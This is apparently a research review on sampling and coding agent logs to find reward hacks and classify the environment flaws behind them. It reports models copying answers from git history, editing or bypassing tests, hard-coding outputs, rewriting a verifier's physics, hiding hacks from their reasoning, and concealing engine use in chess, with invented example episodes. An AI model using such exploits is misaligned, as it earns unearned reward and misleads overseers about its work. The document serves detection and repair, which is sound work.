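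1. It splits each episode into actions, such as a single command or file edit, and has a language model summarise each one in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why it probably did it. The summary leaves out names of files and libraries, so that searching for a function in one codebase looks the same as searching for one in another.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. Another algorithm flattens these into a two-dimensional map.
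3. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, then compares that with the other groups.
4. A person reads actions from the places where one group stands out.

The comparison at a point $x$ on the map, for group $g$ out of $K$ groups, is

$$\Delta_g(x) = \hat f_g(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(x)$$

where $\hat f_g(x)$ is the estimated density of group $g$ at that point. If three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 somewhere, the first group's value there is 0.30 minus the average of the other two, or 0.27. A large positive value means that the first group does something there that the others rarely do.

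Hodoscope picks each action to read by multiplying a weight based on $\Delta_g$ by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, and taking the action with the highest product. It uses distance because the most distinctive actions include many near-copies of one another. Even ordinary regions keep a small weight, so the list eventually includes actions from them.

Zhong and colleagues ran the tool on logs from Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite code removed from a repository. When they compared 15 models, a cluster of commands that browsed the version history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark's builders had removed the code from the files but left it in the history, and the agent was copying it from there. The maintainers deleted the history and reran five affected models.

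| Model | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, apart from rounding, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, each of the four smaller drops is a difference of two tasks and could be partly due to chance. MiniMax-M2.5's larger drop is much harder to explain by chance. Its average running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code, so an unusually quick success may be another sign that an episode is worth reading.

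To measure how much reading the tool saves, the researchers counted how many actions a person would have to examine before finding the first definite hack. They used evaluation runs from Commit0 and from two cases where the exploit was already known. One was ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can't be solved honestly. The other was an evaluation on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and the version history again exposed the answers.

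| Test | Share of actions that were hacks | First hack, random order | First hack, Hodoscope | Hacks in first 20, random | Hacks in first 20, Hodoscope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6th | 1st | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91st | 4th | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29th | 3rd | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The random results are close to what the frequencies predict, since the average wait for something with frequency $p$ is $1/p$. The paper's headline figure, a 6- to 23-fold reduction, is the ratio between the two waits. The advantage is smaller over the first 20 actions, where Hodoscope found between 1.7 and 6 times as many hacks as random reading. That isn't necessarily a weakness for someone who wants new categories, since Hodoscope deliberately moves on to other parts of the map. None of these figures measures how much reading it takes to find every kind of exploit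 in a log.

The researchers also tested the tool with parts removed. Without the comparison between groups, the first hack on ImpossibleBench came 62nd on average instead of fourth, although the other two tests hardly changed. Without the summaries, the first hack on SWE-bench came 31st instead of third. Replacing the language models with cheaper ones from 2024 made little difference. The default set-up cost about $35 for 11,855 actions. At that rate, 100,000 episodes of 50 actions would cost roughly $15,000, so a team with a large log might prefer the cheaper models or a sample.

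Hodoscope's findings can also improve suspicion scores, though not always. In under ten minutes, the researchers picked six examples of hacks from the ImpossibleBench map, which they then added to the instructions of four model judges. They measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hacked episode a higher score than an honest one. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.619 to 0.684 and GPT-4.1 from 0.679 to 0.712, while GPT-5.4-nano barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four, fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of hacks it caught when allowed to flag 5 percent of honest episodes fell from 86 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those particular hacks. A team with a strong judge should probably test any such examples on labeled episodes before using them to decide what people read.

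The main limitation is that Hodoscope needs groups that differ in how much they hack. If every model in the comparison uses the same exploit equally often, the densities cancel out. An exploit that appears in a single episode may not form a visible cluster. Training logs offer some natural comparisons that the paper doesn't include, such as between early and late steps of one run, or between rewarded and unrewarded attempts at the same task. Comparing early and late steps would also highlight everything the model learned in between without hacking, so the reader would have more harmless clusters to dismiss.

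### When in training to sample

The mix of exploits changes during a run. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the episodes are hacks:

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\}$$

Here $H_t$ is the share of hacked episodes at step $t$. This definition puts the onset late, because hacking may have been spreading for a long time before half of episodes are hacked.

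Sampling only after onset over-represents the most successful exploit, because it displaces the others as it spreads. For example, two exploits might each appear in 0.5 percent of episodes early in training, but after onset the first might appear in 60 percent and the second in only 0.05 percent. By the $3/p$ rule, an analyst would need about 600 early episodes to be fairly sure of seeing the second exploit, but 6,000 late ones. The flaw behind the second exploit would still be there, and once a developer repaired the first flaw, the model may well learn to exploit the second in the next run.

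Reading only early episodes isn't enough either, since a small early sample could have missed the hard-coding that later dominated one of the environments built by Deng and colleagues. Their standard run produced 256 episodes per step, so an exploit that occurred in 0.1 percent of episodes would turn up about once every four steps. An analyst who read only a few episodes from each step would probably miss it until it had spread.

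The analyst can't choose in advance which training steps to read episodes from, because the onset of reward hacking is hard to predict. Onset shifted with the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task, and a model that hacked more before training did not always reach it sooner. It also varied between runs with identical settings, so using five runs to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of 24 percent. The SimHack simulator, which learns from a few runs that use less compute, reduced the error to 11 percent. That is accurate enough to plan roughly when to look, but it is simpler to keep the whole log and choose the steps afterwards, using the share of episodes that an automatic detector flags at each step. The analyst can then take similar numbers of episodes from before, around and after onset.

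Episodes from before training are useful too. For one environment, researchers collected 1,024 attempts per problem from each starting model before any reinforcement. Such attempts show how often each exploit occurs before training causes some to displace others.

The simulator also estimates how strongly a hack on one task encourages hacking on others. In each of the three tasks it ranked highest, some attempts hard-coded answers or took a harmful shortcut, and the researchers note that these behaviours were not simply the most frequent failures. If those estimates hold up, some tasks may be worth reading more closely than their share of hacks would suggest.

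### Choosing by what the model says

Searching the model's written reasoning for phrases such as "just make the tests pass" is easy and often works, but it finds only the hacks that are explicit in the reasoning, and training can change how many of them are.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that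 is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

An analyst who relied on the reasoning would have missed at least one in nine hacks at the start of that run and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to compute the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions in the first run.

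Searching the model's reasoning is therefore safer in runs where the reward doesn't depend on that reasoning. Even in those runs, it should be one signal among several, because the model left some hacks out of its reasoning from the start. Searches for actions, such as opening a verifier file, don't depend on the model describing what it did.

### Weighting the results

If an analyst deliberately oversamples suspicious episodes, the share of hacks in the sample will not match the share in the log. Weighting the episodes corrects for this if the analyst knows how likely each one was to be chosen.

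Suppose a run has 100,000 episodes and a detector flags 2,000 of them. The analyst draws 200 flagged episodes at random and finds 60 hacks, then draws 300 unflagged episodes at random and finds 3. The raw sample has 63 hacks in 500 episodes, or 12.6 percent. To estimate the number in the whole log, the analyst scales up each group separately:

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{60}{200} + 98{,}000 \times \frac{3}{300} = 600 + 980 = 1{,}580$$

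That is about 1.6 percent of the log, an eighth of the raw figure. It also suggests that the detector missed more hacks than it caught, which reading only the flagged episodes could not have revealed.

The estimate of 980 unflagged hacks is very uncertain because it rests on only three episodes, each of which adds about 327 to the estimate. If the analyst had found two hacks instead of three, the estimate would have been 653. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for 3 out of 300 is 0.21 to 2.9 percent, or about 200 to 2,800 hacks. The interval for the flagged group is much narrower, at roughly 470 to 740, so reading more flagged episodes would hardly improve the estimate of the total. If the analyst read 3,000 unflagged episodes and found 30 hacks, the estimate would still be 980, but the interval would shrink to about 660 to 1,400.

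Estimates for individual kinds of exploit are even less precise. If one of the three unflagged hacks was of a kind new to the analyst, the best estimate is that the unflagged part of the log contains 327 like it, with an interval from 8 to about 1,800. The analyst can say that the kind exists and add it to the codebook, but can't usefully rank it against the others. Even if the 300 unflagged episodes had contained no hacks, the $3/p$ rule, solved for $p$, would still allow a rate of up to 1 percent, or 980 hacks.

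Episodes also need different weights if the analyst takes equal numbers from before and after onset and one period is ten times as long as the other. Episodes chosen by following hunches or clicking around a map have no known selection probability, so they can't be weighted. They can still add categories to a codebook, but the analyst should leave them out of any count.

For these reasons, part of every sample should be random, however good the detector is. Every method of selection can miss some hacks, but only random selection doesn't depend on somebody's idea of what a hack looks like. None of the studies establishes how large the random part should be. In the example above, it was 300 of the 500 episodes, which was enough to show that the detector was missing a lot but not how much. It seems reasonable to start by choosing half the episodes at random from all stages of training, and to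 add more if the unflagged ones keep turning up hacks. The analyst will also need the random episodes later to estimate how many kinds of exploit remain unseen.

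## How is a logged episode turned into codes?

In open coding, the analyst reads one episode from the task description to the verifier's verdict and writes a short label, called a code, wherever something helps explain how the model got its reward. The analyst must first decide what to treat as one case, because every later count depends on that choice.

### What counts as one case

Suppose a model rewrites one test, finds that a second still fails, and rewrites that too. It then installs a fake version of a library that the tests import, which would have been enough on its own to earn the reward. An analyst would count three hacks by action, two by exploit path (a separate causal route to unearned reward), and one by episode. The two edits count as one path because both relied on the same writable test file.

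Counting hacks by action can give a very different result from counting them by episode. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents a benchmark of 169 hacked episodes from agents that carry out research. The median episode has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. Hacks therefore make up less than half a percent of the actions in a typical episode, although every episode in the set is hacked. One episode has 383 hacking commands and would outweigh dozens of others in a count by action. The researchers inserted the hacks themselves in 128 of the episodes, so the median of one partly reflects their method.

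Zheng and colleagues found hacking in 314 of 456 evaluation runs and counted 419 exploit paths in them, treating repeated tries through the same channel as one path. Eighty of the runs had more than one path, averaging 2.3 each. Giving each episode only one label would have missed the extra paths. It would also lose information in the synthetic TRACE dataset, where Deshpande and colleagues report that about 39 percent of episodes contain more than one kind of hack.

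The exploit path is the most useful unit for a taxonomy of flaws, because each path leads back to something in the environment that a developer can repair. Analysts still attach codes to single actions, because the evidence is there. They calculate rates over whole episodes, because they sampled episodes and know the selection probabilities only for those. If every code carries an episode number and a path number, the team can later count actions, paths and episodes.

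### What to write down

Each code needs a label, the step where the action occurs, a quotation from the log, a memo, and a note of whether the exploit obtained the reward.

The label should describe what the log shows. "Replaces assertions with print statements" is better than "test tampering", which is already a category, and much better than "deceives the grader", which includes a guess about motive. A few words are enough, and the automated coder built by Lu and colleagues uses two to five words. The label should also name what the model acted on, such as a test file or an answer key, because the repair depends on it.

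The step number and quotation let a second reader check the code without rereading the whole episode. In the memo, the analyst explains why the action might be an exploit, what in the environment seems to have allowed it, and what evidence would settle any doubt.

A model can try a hack, fail, and then solve the task, so whether the exploit obtained the reward is a separate question from whether the episode did. The answer may be yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" will be common if the team kept only transcripts. Zheng and colleagues found almost no exploit attempts linked to the reward in the benchmarks' own records.

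The eight invented episodes below are coded in this way. In each, a model had to repair a small Python program and received full reward.

| Episode | Evidence in the log | Open code | Memo | Did the exploit obtain the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Step 14: `assert total == 42` becomes `assert True` | Replaces assertion in test file | The verifier ran the edited copy. A clean copy would have failed this program. | Yes |
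| E2 | Step 22: the model defines a result whose equality check always returns true | Replaces comparison used by tests | The test file is unchanged. The model's code runs in the same process as the tests, so it can decide how they compare values. | Yes |
| E3 | Step 9: a Git command prints a commit titled "Fix rounding error"; step 12: the model submits the same change | Prints later commit; submits its change | The commit is newer than the version the model was given. The program now works, but the model did not find the bug. | Yes |
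| E4 | Step 6: the model opens `expected.json`; step 11: its program returns the values in that file | Opens expected-output file; returns stored answers | Opening the file could have been innocent exploration. Why was it in the workspace? | Yes |
| E5 | Step 18: `if n == 7: return 21`, and a similar line for each visible test | Hard-codes visible test cases | The task showed these tests on purpose. The verifier has no others, so nothing checks a new input. | Yes |
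| E6 | Step 20: the program exits with status 0 before any test runs | Exits before tests run | The verifier reads status 0 as a pass and never checks that the tests finished. | Yes |
| E7 | Step 31: the model submits an empty file; the verifier prints "0 failed" | Submits empty file | The model had run out of time, so this may be an accident. No test ran here either. Compare E6. | Yes, perhaps unintentionally |
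| E8 | Step 12: an edit to the test file returns "Permission denied"; step 19: the model repairs the bug | Tries to edit test file; repairs bug | The unmodified tests pass. The attempt shows what the model looks for and that the file permissions held. | No |

The table has eleven codes, seven exploit paths that obtained reward and one failed attempt.

### Borrowing a protocol from the study of failures

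*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how people coded agent logs, although it covers ordinary failures rather than reward hacking. Three annotators independently coded failed runs from retail customer service, the diagnosis of cloud-service incidents, and open-ended web and file tasks.

The annotators first marked every failure, defined as any point where the agent made no progress towards a correct outcome. For each one, even if the agent later recovered, they recorded the step, an open code and a reason. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover. As they went, they compared new codes with old ones and reused an old one where it fitted.

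One run shows why they kept these two stages apart. A web-browsing agent repeatedly failed to obtain a PDF, but the coordinating agent recovered by passing the job to an agent that handles files. At step 33, that agent tried to open a file that did not exist. In an earlier dataset, the outcome was attributed to a failure to obtain the PDF at step 3, but Barke and colleagues chose step 33 as the critical failure because the run never recovered from it.

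Marking every failure produces a lot of repetition. The annotators found 295 failures in 44 runs of one system, and 22 in a single run. At least 17 of those 22 are instances of two problems: a browsing agent could not find information for a given date, and a coordinator kept trying to use email. An analyst would need to merge the repeats to see what had gone wrong.

Annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average run, or 62.5 hours on all 170. The earlier estimate of five minutes to read each episode is therefore optimistic for long episodes. At 22 minutes each, a sample of 500 would take about 183 hours.

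An analyst of reward hacks has to change this protocol, because a hacked episode looks like a success. There is no final error to trace back to an earlier mistake, and a model that rewrites its tests appears to be doing very well if reward is the only measure. The analyst needs an independent idea of what an honest solution involves. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding agent, describes a useful procedure for this. Its language model judge first compares the problem, the submitted change and the reference fix, and only then considers the suspicious commands.

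The critical failure also needs a counterpart, and a reasonable choice is the earliest action without which the exploit path would not have produced the reward. In E4, this action is opening the answer file at step 6, because the model could not otherwise have returned the stored answers. If an episode has two independent exploit paths, the model would still get the reward with either one removed, so the analyst has to apply the test to each path as if the other were absent.

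The analyst also has to read the middle of the episode. In Zheng and colleagues' evaluation runs, the median first exploit attempt came 60 percent of the way through and the median first success came at 76 percent, often after much legitimate work.

### Attempts that fail, and edits that were not needed

If analysts code only successful exploits, they lose evidence about what the model tries and which defences work. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 173,561 coding episodes two labels. One recorded whether the final files contained a shortcut, and the other recorded whether the shortcut had also passed the visible tests while failing hidden ones. The prompts encouraged shortcuts, which were rare without that encouragement.

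The initial analysis covered only episodes that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file. An audit of the rest found failed attempts, and examining those groups more closely added 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. Even the improved labels would miss E8, because they describe the final files and the refused edit left no trace there. An analyst also has to read the commands.

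*FrogNano* similarly distinguishes "present" behaviour from "effective" behaviour. Its verifier overwrites certain test files before grading, so weakening one of those tests is present but ineffective. "Effective" means only that the behaviour could plausibly have changed the reward, so the coding record should distinguish it from behaviour shown to have done so. By contrast, Bercovich and colleagues put every run that earned no reward in a single class, which groups failed exploits with failed honest work.

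*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that an exploit in the submitted code may not have affected the result. An early exit like the one in E6, or an always-equal object like the one in E2, may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. The researchers therefore score each submission again with a stricter verifier. They confirm a hack when the code contains a known exploit and the submission passes the ordinary verifier but fails the strict one. They also require a known exploit because a strict verifier can reject a submission for unrelated reasons.

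A model can tamper with the tests and still solve the problem. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) evaluated eight models on nine programming problems whose checkers had known defects, such as rejecting valid answers. The models edited test files in 95 of 1,440 episodes. An independent check found the solution correct in 70 of these. In another 10, the solution was wrong but the altered checker passed it. In the remaining 15, the solution either was wrong and not recorded as a pass, or could not be judged.

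Gomez counted all 95 as hacks. Researchers can set a definition based on the act before the study begins, and it does not depend on a later judgement about the solution. But this definition also gives a much higher hacking rate. Without any intervention, the models hacked in 23.6 percent of episodes. Leaving out the 30 episodes with edited tests and correct solutions would reduce that to 15.3 percent.

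Most of the 70 episodes are not reward hacks if the term means getting reward without doing the intended work, but they still belong in the coding record. They show that the model could write to the test file, and many may also show that a checker rejects good answers. In 68 of a wider set of 103 such episodes, the model raised a concern about the test infrastructure in its reasoning or code comments. An analyst can quote these remarks as evidence of a second flaw, which a count of hacks would not show.

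### Legitimate shortcuts and poor solutions

Much of what looks like hacking is ordinary programming. In *FrogNano*'s evaluation, simple search rules flagged 546 of 2,499 episodes, and the judge confirmed only 31 of those as hacks. The paper's written rules for telling hacks from ordinary programming are also useful to people who assign codes to episodes.

One rule deals with repository history, as in E3. Programmers often read old commits to find out when a bug appeared, so reading an earlier version is legitimate even if it resembles the fix. Reading a commit is a leak if the commit is newer than the version the model received, concerns the same problem and influences the submission. The commit's date is the best evidence. Coding E3 as "reads Git history" would omit the fact that makes it an exploit.

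Changing a test can also be legitimate, because the old test has to change when a correct repair changes what the program should do. *FrogNano*'s criterion is whether the reference fix would make the new assertion true. In one example, the reference fix removed an error that a function used to raise when called without arguments, so an agent that updated the test to expect a value instead had done nothing wrong. The criterion is harder to apply when an agent makes an honest but mistaken repair and updates the test to match. About five of the paper's judgements were close to this boundary.

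Sources also disagree about whether reading a test file counts as hacking. Gomez does not count it if the model leaves the file unchanged. *FrogNano* allows an agent to read visible tests but records a violation if it obtains hidden ones, even if it never uses them. If a team codes opening the file and returning its answers separately, as in E4, it can apply either rule later without going back to the log.

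Poor solutions are harder to classify, because a bad program can pass weak tests without any attempt to cheat. *FrogNano* distinguishes changes that repair the underlying behaviour from changes that only make the reported example avoid it. One of its positive examples switches to a different method for matrices with at least five rows, the size at which the reported failure begins. A condition like that could be correct in another program, so the analyst has to understand the bug before choosing a code.

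Apparent hard-coding can be harmless. A human auditor of the dataset from Jiang and colleagues rejected two labels because the program's constant output was correct for every input. In another 150 episodes, the program contained a shortcut but still passed the hidden tests, usually because the model had taken a routine that already worked and added special cases for the visible inputs. E5 differs from those episodes because its program has no general routine.

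Some cases will remain undecided. Gomez's code-reading judge has a separate class for "heuristic" solutions, which show no sign of targeting the tests but can't be fully verified as general. *FrogNano* allows a verdict of "unclear" and tells its judge that a false accusation is worse than an abstention. That rule is sensible for measuring how often a model hacks, but an analyst building a taxonomy should keep the unclear episodes and return to them after reading more, because an unfamiliar exploit may look unclear the first time.

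E7 shows that intent isn't always needed. *FrogNano* treats an empty submission as a sign of a timeout or formatting failure and never as a hack. That makes sense when an empty submission earns nothing, but in E7 it earned full reward, so the next training update would reinforce whatever the model did before it, whether or not the model meant to exploit anything.

### When a hack depends on how the task is read

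Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a strong program. The prompt presented the game as a test of "your ability to play chess", and only a win earned credit. Astra had access to a chess engine and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never disclosed using the engine in its final answer.

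Hoang then linked the phrase to a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out through one's own knowledge and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines. With this definition, Astra used no engine in five games and lost them all. Hoang tried 41 variations to find a shorter wording and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was nearly as effective as the full definition, and Astra used an engine in one of the ten games.

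Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one. The experiment shows that the wording mattered, but it can't fully separate the two explanations, because a model that understood the original intention might also comply once the prompt became more explicit. Brendan Long, commenting on the post, objects that people who use a model for real work can't try every wording first and need it to do what they meant the first time.

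An analyst classifying environment flaws does not have to settle that dispute, because under either explanation the original task rewarded wins that did not measure the model's own chess ability. The analyst can code the action as "uses engine to choose moves", quote the instruction, and note in the memo that the instruction did not rule out engines. The possible flaws are the ambiguous wording and the available engine.

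Coders should judge the behaviour by what the designer wanted, even if the prompt states a different goal. In one prompt, Jiang and colleagues told the model that printing the expected outputs for the example inputs counted as success. A hard-coded program met that criterion, but the researchers still labelled it a shortcut because they wanted a general solution that would pass the hidden tests.

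If the log contains evidence that the model understood a rule, the analyst should quote it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a software-engineering run in which an agent acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then wrote a new file into the test directory. Clearer wording might have been enough in the chess task, but it probably would not have stopped this agent. A developer would have to restrict access to the directory or have the verifier ignore anything the agent adds there.

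## How are codes grouped into categories of environment flaw?

Open codes describe what the model did, but a developer needs to know what to repair. The log rarely records that directly, so the analyst has to infer the flaw from the exploit and then group related flaws, which is the purpose of axial coding.

### Condition, action and consequence

*Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) describes axial coding as relating categories to their subcategories and testing those relations against the data. For each category, the analyst looks for the conditions that gave rise to it, the context, the actions people took, and the consequences. The paper's running example is "comfort work", which is what nurses do to comfort patients. An analyst who sees a nurse doing it checks the notes for what prompted it, how the nurse did it, and what resulted.

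For a reward hack, the condition is a property of the environment, the action is the exploit, and the consequence is the reward the verifier gave. In E1, one of the eight invented episodes, a model asked to repair a Python program replaced an assertion in a test file. The condition was that the verifier ran the model's copy of the tests. The consequence was full reward for a program that still had its bug.

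Corbin and Strauss distinguish a category from a heading that only groups codes together. For example, an analyst could group pacing oneself, resting, taking medication and watching one's diet under "self strategies for controlling illness", but this is only a heading until the analyst has worked out when people use these strategies and what follows from them. "Test tampering" is also only a heading. A developer can learn from it that several episodes involved tests, but not why the tampering earned reward.

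The proposed links stay provisional until the data support them repeatedly, and one contrary case isn't enough to reject them. Suppose an analyst believes that nurses respond to cancer patients' pain with touch and soothing talk as well as medication, then sees a nurse who does not. Corbin and Strauss advise finding out what was different on that occasion. Similarly, in E8 the model tried to edit the test file, as in E1, but the operating system blocked the edit and the attempt earned no reward. The comparison suggests that write access made the exploit in E1 possible.

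### Does the template force the data?

Barney Glaser, who founded grounded theory with Strauss, rejected axial coding. In a 1992 book he accused Strauss and Corbin of forcing categories on the data instead of letting them emerge, as Kelle (2005) recounts in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*. Glaser and Holton (2004), in *Remodeling Grounded Theory*, add that an analyst should not assume the data will show a process, because process is only one of more than 18 families of organising ideas and its relevance has to emerge. They also warn against starting from a professional's interest in the subject.

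A taxonomy of environment flaws breaks both rules. Whoever builds it starts from a developer's interest in repairs and assumes that a repeated behaviour has a cause in the environment. A training run on the board game Diplomacy shows that this assumption can be wrong.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logs from two runs in which a large Qwen3 model learned a game where seven players negotiate and compete for territory. The reward included 1 point for each supply centre gained and 0.02 for each message sent during movement phases, so 50 messages earned as much as the basic reward for one centre. In the successful run, the model learned to send duplicate messages. The researchers detected this by passing the logs through a second model and tracking which of the second model's internal features became more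 active over training. They then found that the model playing the game had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Text searches confirmed that both habits became more frequent late in the run.

An analyst who filled in the template mechanically would record two flaws. The first is real, because the bonus counted messages regardless of their content. The analyst would have to invent a condition for the second, because no reward depended on the diary entries.

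Yan and colleagues think that the rewarded habit spilled over into a similar action. They did not test this by changing the reward, and they saw it in only one run, so a general drift towards repetition is also possible. The training algorithm, GRPO, may have contributed, because it gives each episode a single score and reinforces every action in a high-scoring episode, including those that contributed nothing. An analyst should still code the diary entries, note that they earned nothing, and list the message bonus as a possible source. Retraining without the bonus would be a better check, but the training in this study cost about $30,000.

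Kelle thinks Glaser's objection is exaggerated but has some basis. The template comes from one school of social theory, but its idea of people acting for a purpose under certain conditions is broad enough to suit many other schools. Working without any template has drawbacks too. Junior researchers who had asked Kelle for advice tried to read their material with no preconceptions, coded every marginal incident, and ended up with more than they could handle. Kelle also points out that analysts can't work out which events are causes from an abstract term such as "cause" alone. They need to know the subject, which for reward hacks includes how a verifier collects its inputs and what it does after a crash.

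Seidel and Urquhart (2013) observed in *On Emergence and Forcing in Information Systems Grounded Theory Studies* that the two sides had argued without empirical evidence of forcing. They examined published studies that had used Strauss and Corbin's procedures and concluded that researchers construct grounded theories through conscious decisions and do not simply discover them. If so, an analyst should record those decisions.

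The template seems worth the risk for environment flaws, because its first question is the one developers need answered. But the analyst must be free to answer "none found" or "outside this episode". For example, "outside this episode" would have fit the cases where Anthropic's model wrote notes to a reviewer on tasks that had no reviewer.

### From the exploit to the flaw

Analysts infer the flaw from the exploit by what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. As Kelle explains it, the analyst starts with a surprising fact, finds an explanation that would make it unsurprising, and so has reason to suspect that the explanation is true. In E1, the surprising fact is that a faulty program earned full reward, which would be unsurprising if the verifier had run the edited tests.

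Other explanations would fit the reward equally well. The verifier might have run its own clean tests, which were too weak to catch the bug, or it might have crashed and counted the crash as a pass. Each flaw needs a different fix, but the model's commands would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the analyst needs the test file that the verifier ran and a record of which tests finished.

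A replay is stronger evidence. The analyst grades the same submission again with one thing changed, such as a clean copy of the tests. If the reward disappears, the writable test file was very likely the flaw. One replay can settle the question for one environment, but the analyst would have to check more environments to learn whether a whole batch shares the flaw.

Sometimes the model takes no forbidden action. Zheng and colleagues describe an evaluation task in which the model had to write a program that generated walking, jumping and running motions for a simulated robot. The submitted program also rewrote the verifier's description of the robot, making the robot almost massless so that nearly any motion could pass. The model wrote only its own files, as the task allowed. The robot's description changed later, when the verifier ran the submission, so an analyst searching the log for writes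 to protected files would have found none. The evidence was in the content of the submission and in its revisions, one of which fixed a bug in the tampering code.

Cases like this help explain why the language model that judged runs without the host's records was right only 36 percent of the time, worse than chance. Zheng and colleagues had it judge 40 runs from 26 tasks, three times each. By majority vote, it missed 65 percent of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest ones as hacked.

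The full system's 96 percent accuracy was measured on a different set of runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as failures would lower that accuracy to 84 percent. Of the 121 correct verdicts, 34 were on runs of the tasks' own reference solutions, which were probably easy to judge. The gap between the two figures is still large, and identifying the flaw is harder than deciding whether a run contains a hack.

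### Grouping the eight episodes

Seven of the invented episodes earned reward through an exploit, and they fall into four categories of flaw.

| Category | Episodes | Condition | What the model did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writable checker | E1, E2 | The model can change the tests or how they compare values | Replaced an assertion; replaced the comparison | Keep the tests and the comparison out of reach of the model's code |
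| Exposed answers | E3, E4 | The workspace contains the official fix or the expected outputs | Submitted a later commit's change; returned stored answers | Remove later commits and answer files |
| Failure scored as a pass | E6, E7 | The verifier accepts a result when no test has run | Exited early; submitted an empty file | Require proof that every test ran and passed |
| Weak tests | E5 | The verifier checks only the inputs shown in the task | Hard-coded the visible cases | Add tests with new inputs |

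A classification of exploits would group E4 and E5 together, because both programs return stored values instead of calculating anything, but they need different repairs. Deleting an answer file would not fix E5, where the task shows its tests on purpose. New inputs would fix E5, but they would catch the program in E4 only if the answers to those inputs were kept out of the file.

The verifier failed in the same way in E6 and E7, and one repair fixes both, though these two episodes look less alike. One program exits before the tests start, and the other is an empty file from a model that had run out of time.

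Grouping E1 with E2 is more debatable. A clean copy of the test file would fix E1 but not E2, because the tests in E2 were never changed. To fix E2, the developer has to run the model's program separately, take back plain data, and compare the values somewhere the program can't reach. Keeping the verifier's own tests there too would also fix E1. The two episodes can therefore share a category, but the codebook should keep them as subtypes, since a developer who only restored the test file would leave E2 unfixed.

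E8 adds no flaw to the count because the file permissions blocked the write, but it belongs in the records as a failed attempt on a writable checker.

A full codebook entry for the first category might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Writable checker |
| Definition | The model can change something the verifier relies on for its verdict, and the verifier uses the changed version. |
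| Include | Edits to tests that the verifier then runs. Changes to a library or tool that the verifier calls. Submitted code that changes how the tests compare values. |
| Exclude | Reading tests or answers without changing them: use *exposed answers*. Stopping the tests early, where an accidental stop would also have passed: use *failure scored as a pass*. Edits that the system refuses or the verifier discards: record a failed attempt. Test changes that a correct solution requires: not an exploit. |
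| Subtypes | (a) The model can edit the tests or tools. (b) The model's code can alter the comparison while the tests run. |
| Evidence | The versions of the tests and tools that the verifier used. If only the transcript survives, mark the flaw "suspected". |
| Confirming test | Grade the same submission with clean tests and a separate comparison. Losing the reward confirms the flaw. If the solution is correct anyway, repeat the exploit with one known to be wrong. |
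| Examples | E1 for subtype (a), E2 for subtype (b) |
| Near misses | E6, where the program exits early; E8, where the system refuses the edit |

The exclusion for tests that stop early is probably the hardest to apply. In E6 the model's program interfered with the tests, so an annotator might reasonably choose *writable checker*. The entry assigns the episode to another category because an accidental crash with the same exit status would also have passed, so the developer should start with how the verifier treats unfinished runs.

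### The seven dimensions of BenchShield

Zheng and colleagues applied the same idea to 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public evaluation runs on three benchmarks. They kept only runs with complete records, including the task package, the agent's actions and the verifier's output. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, supplied 383 of the 456 runs, and researchers had prompted some of the exploits, so the 69 percent of runs with reward hacking is not an estimate of how often agents hack.

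The person who contributed a run initially judged whether it contained a hack. The annotators then divided the hacked runs into 419 exploit paths. For each path, they recorded the main weakness, any further weaknesses in causal order, and the first enabling condition. They also marked when the agent began exploring, prepared the exploit, first attempted it, first succeeded, and obtained the result. Three annotators independently reviewed every record before the team settled disagreements.

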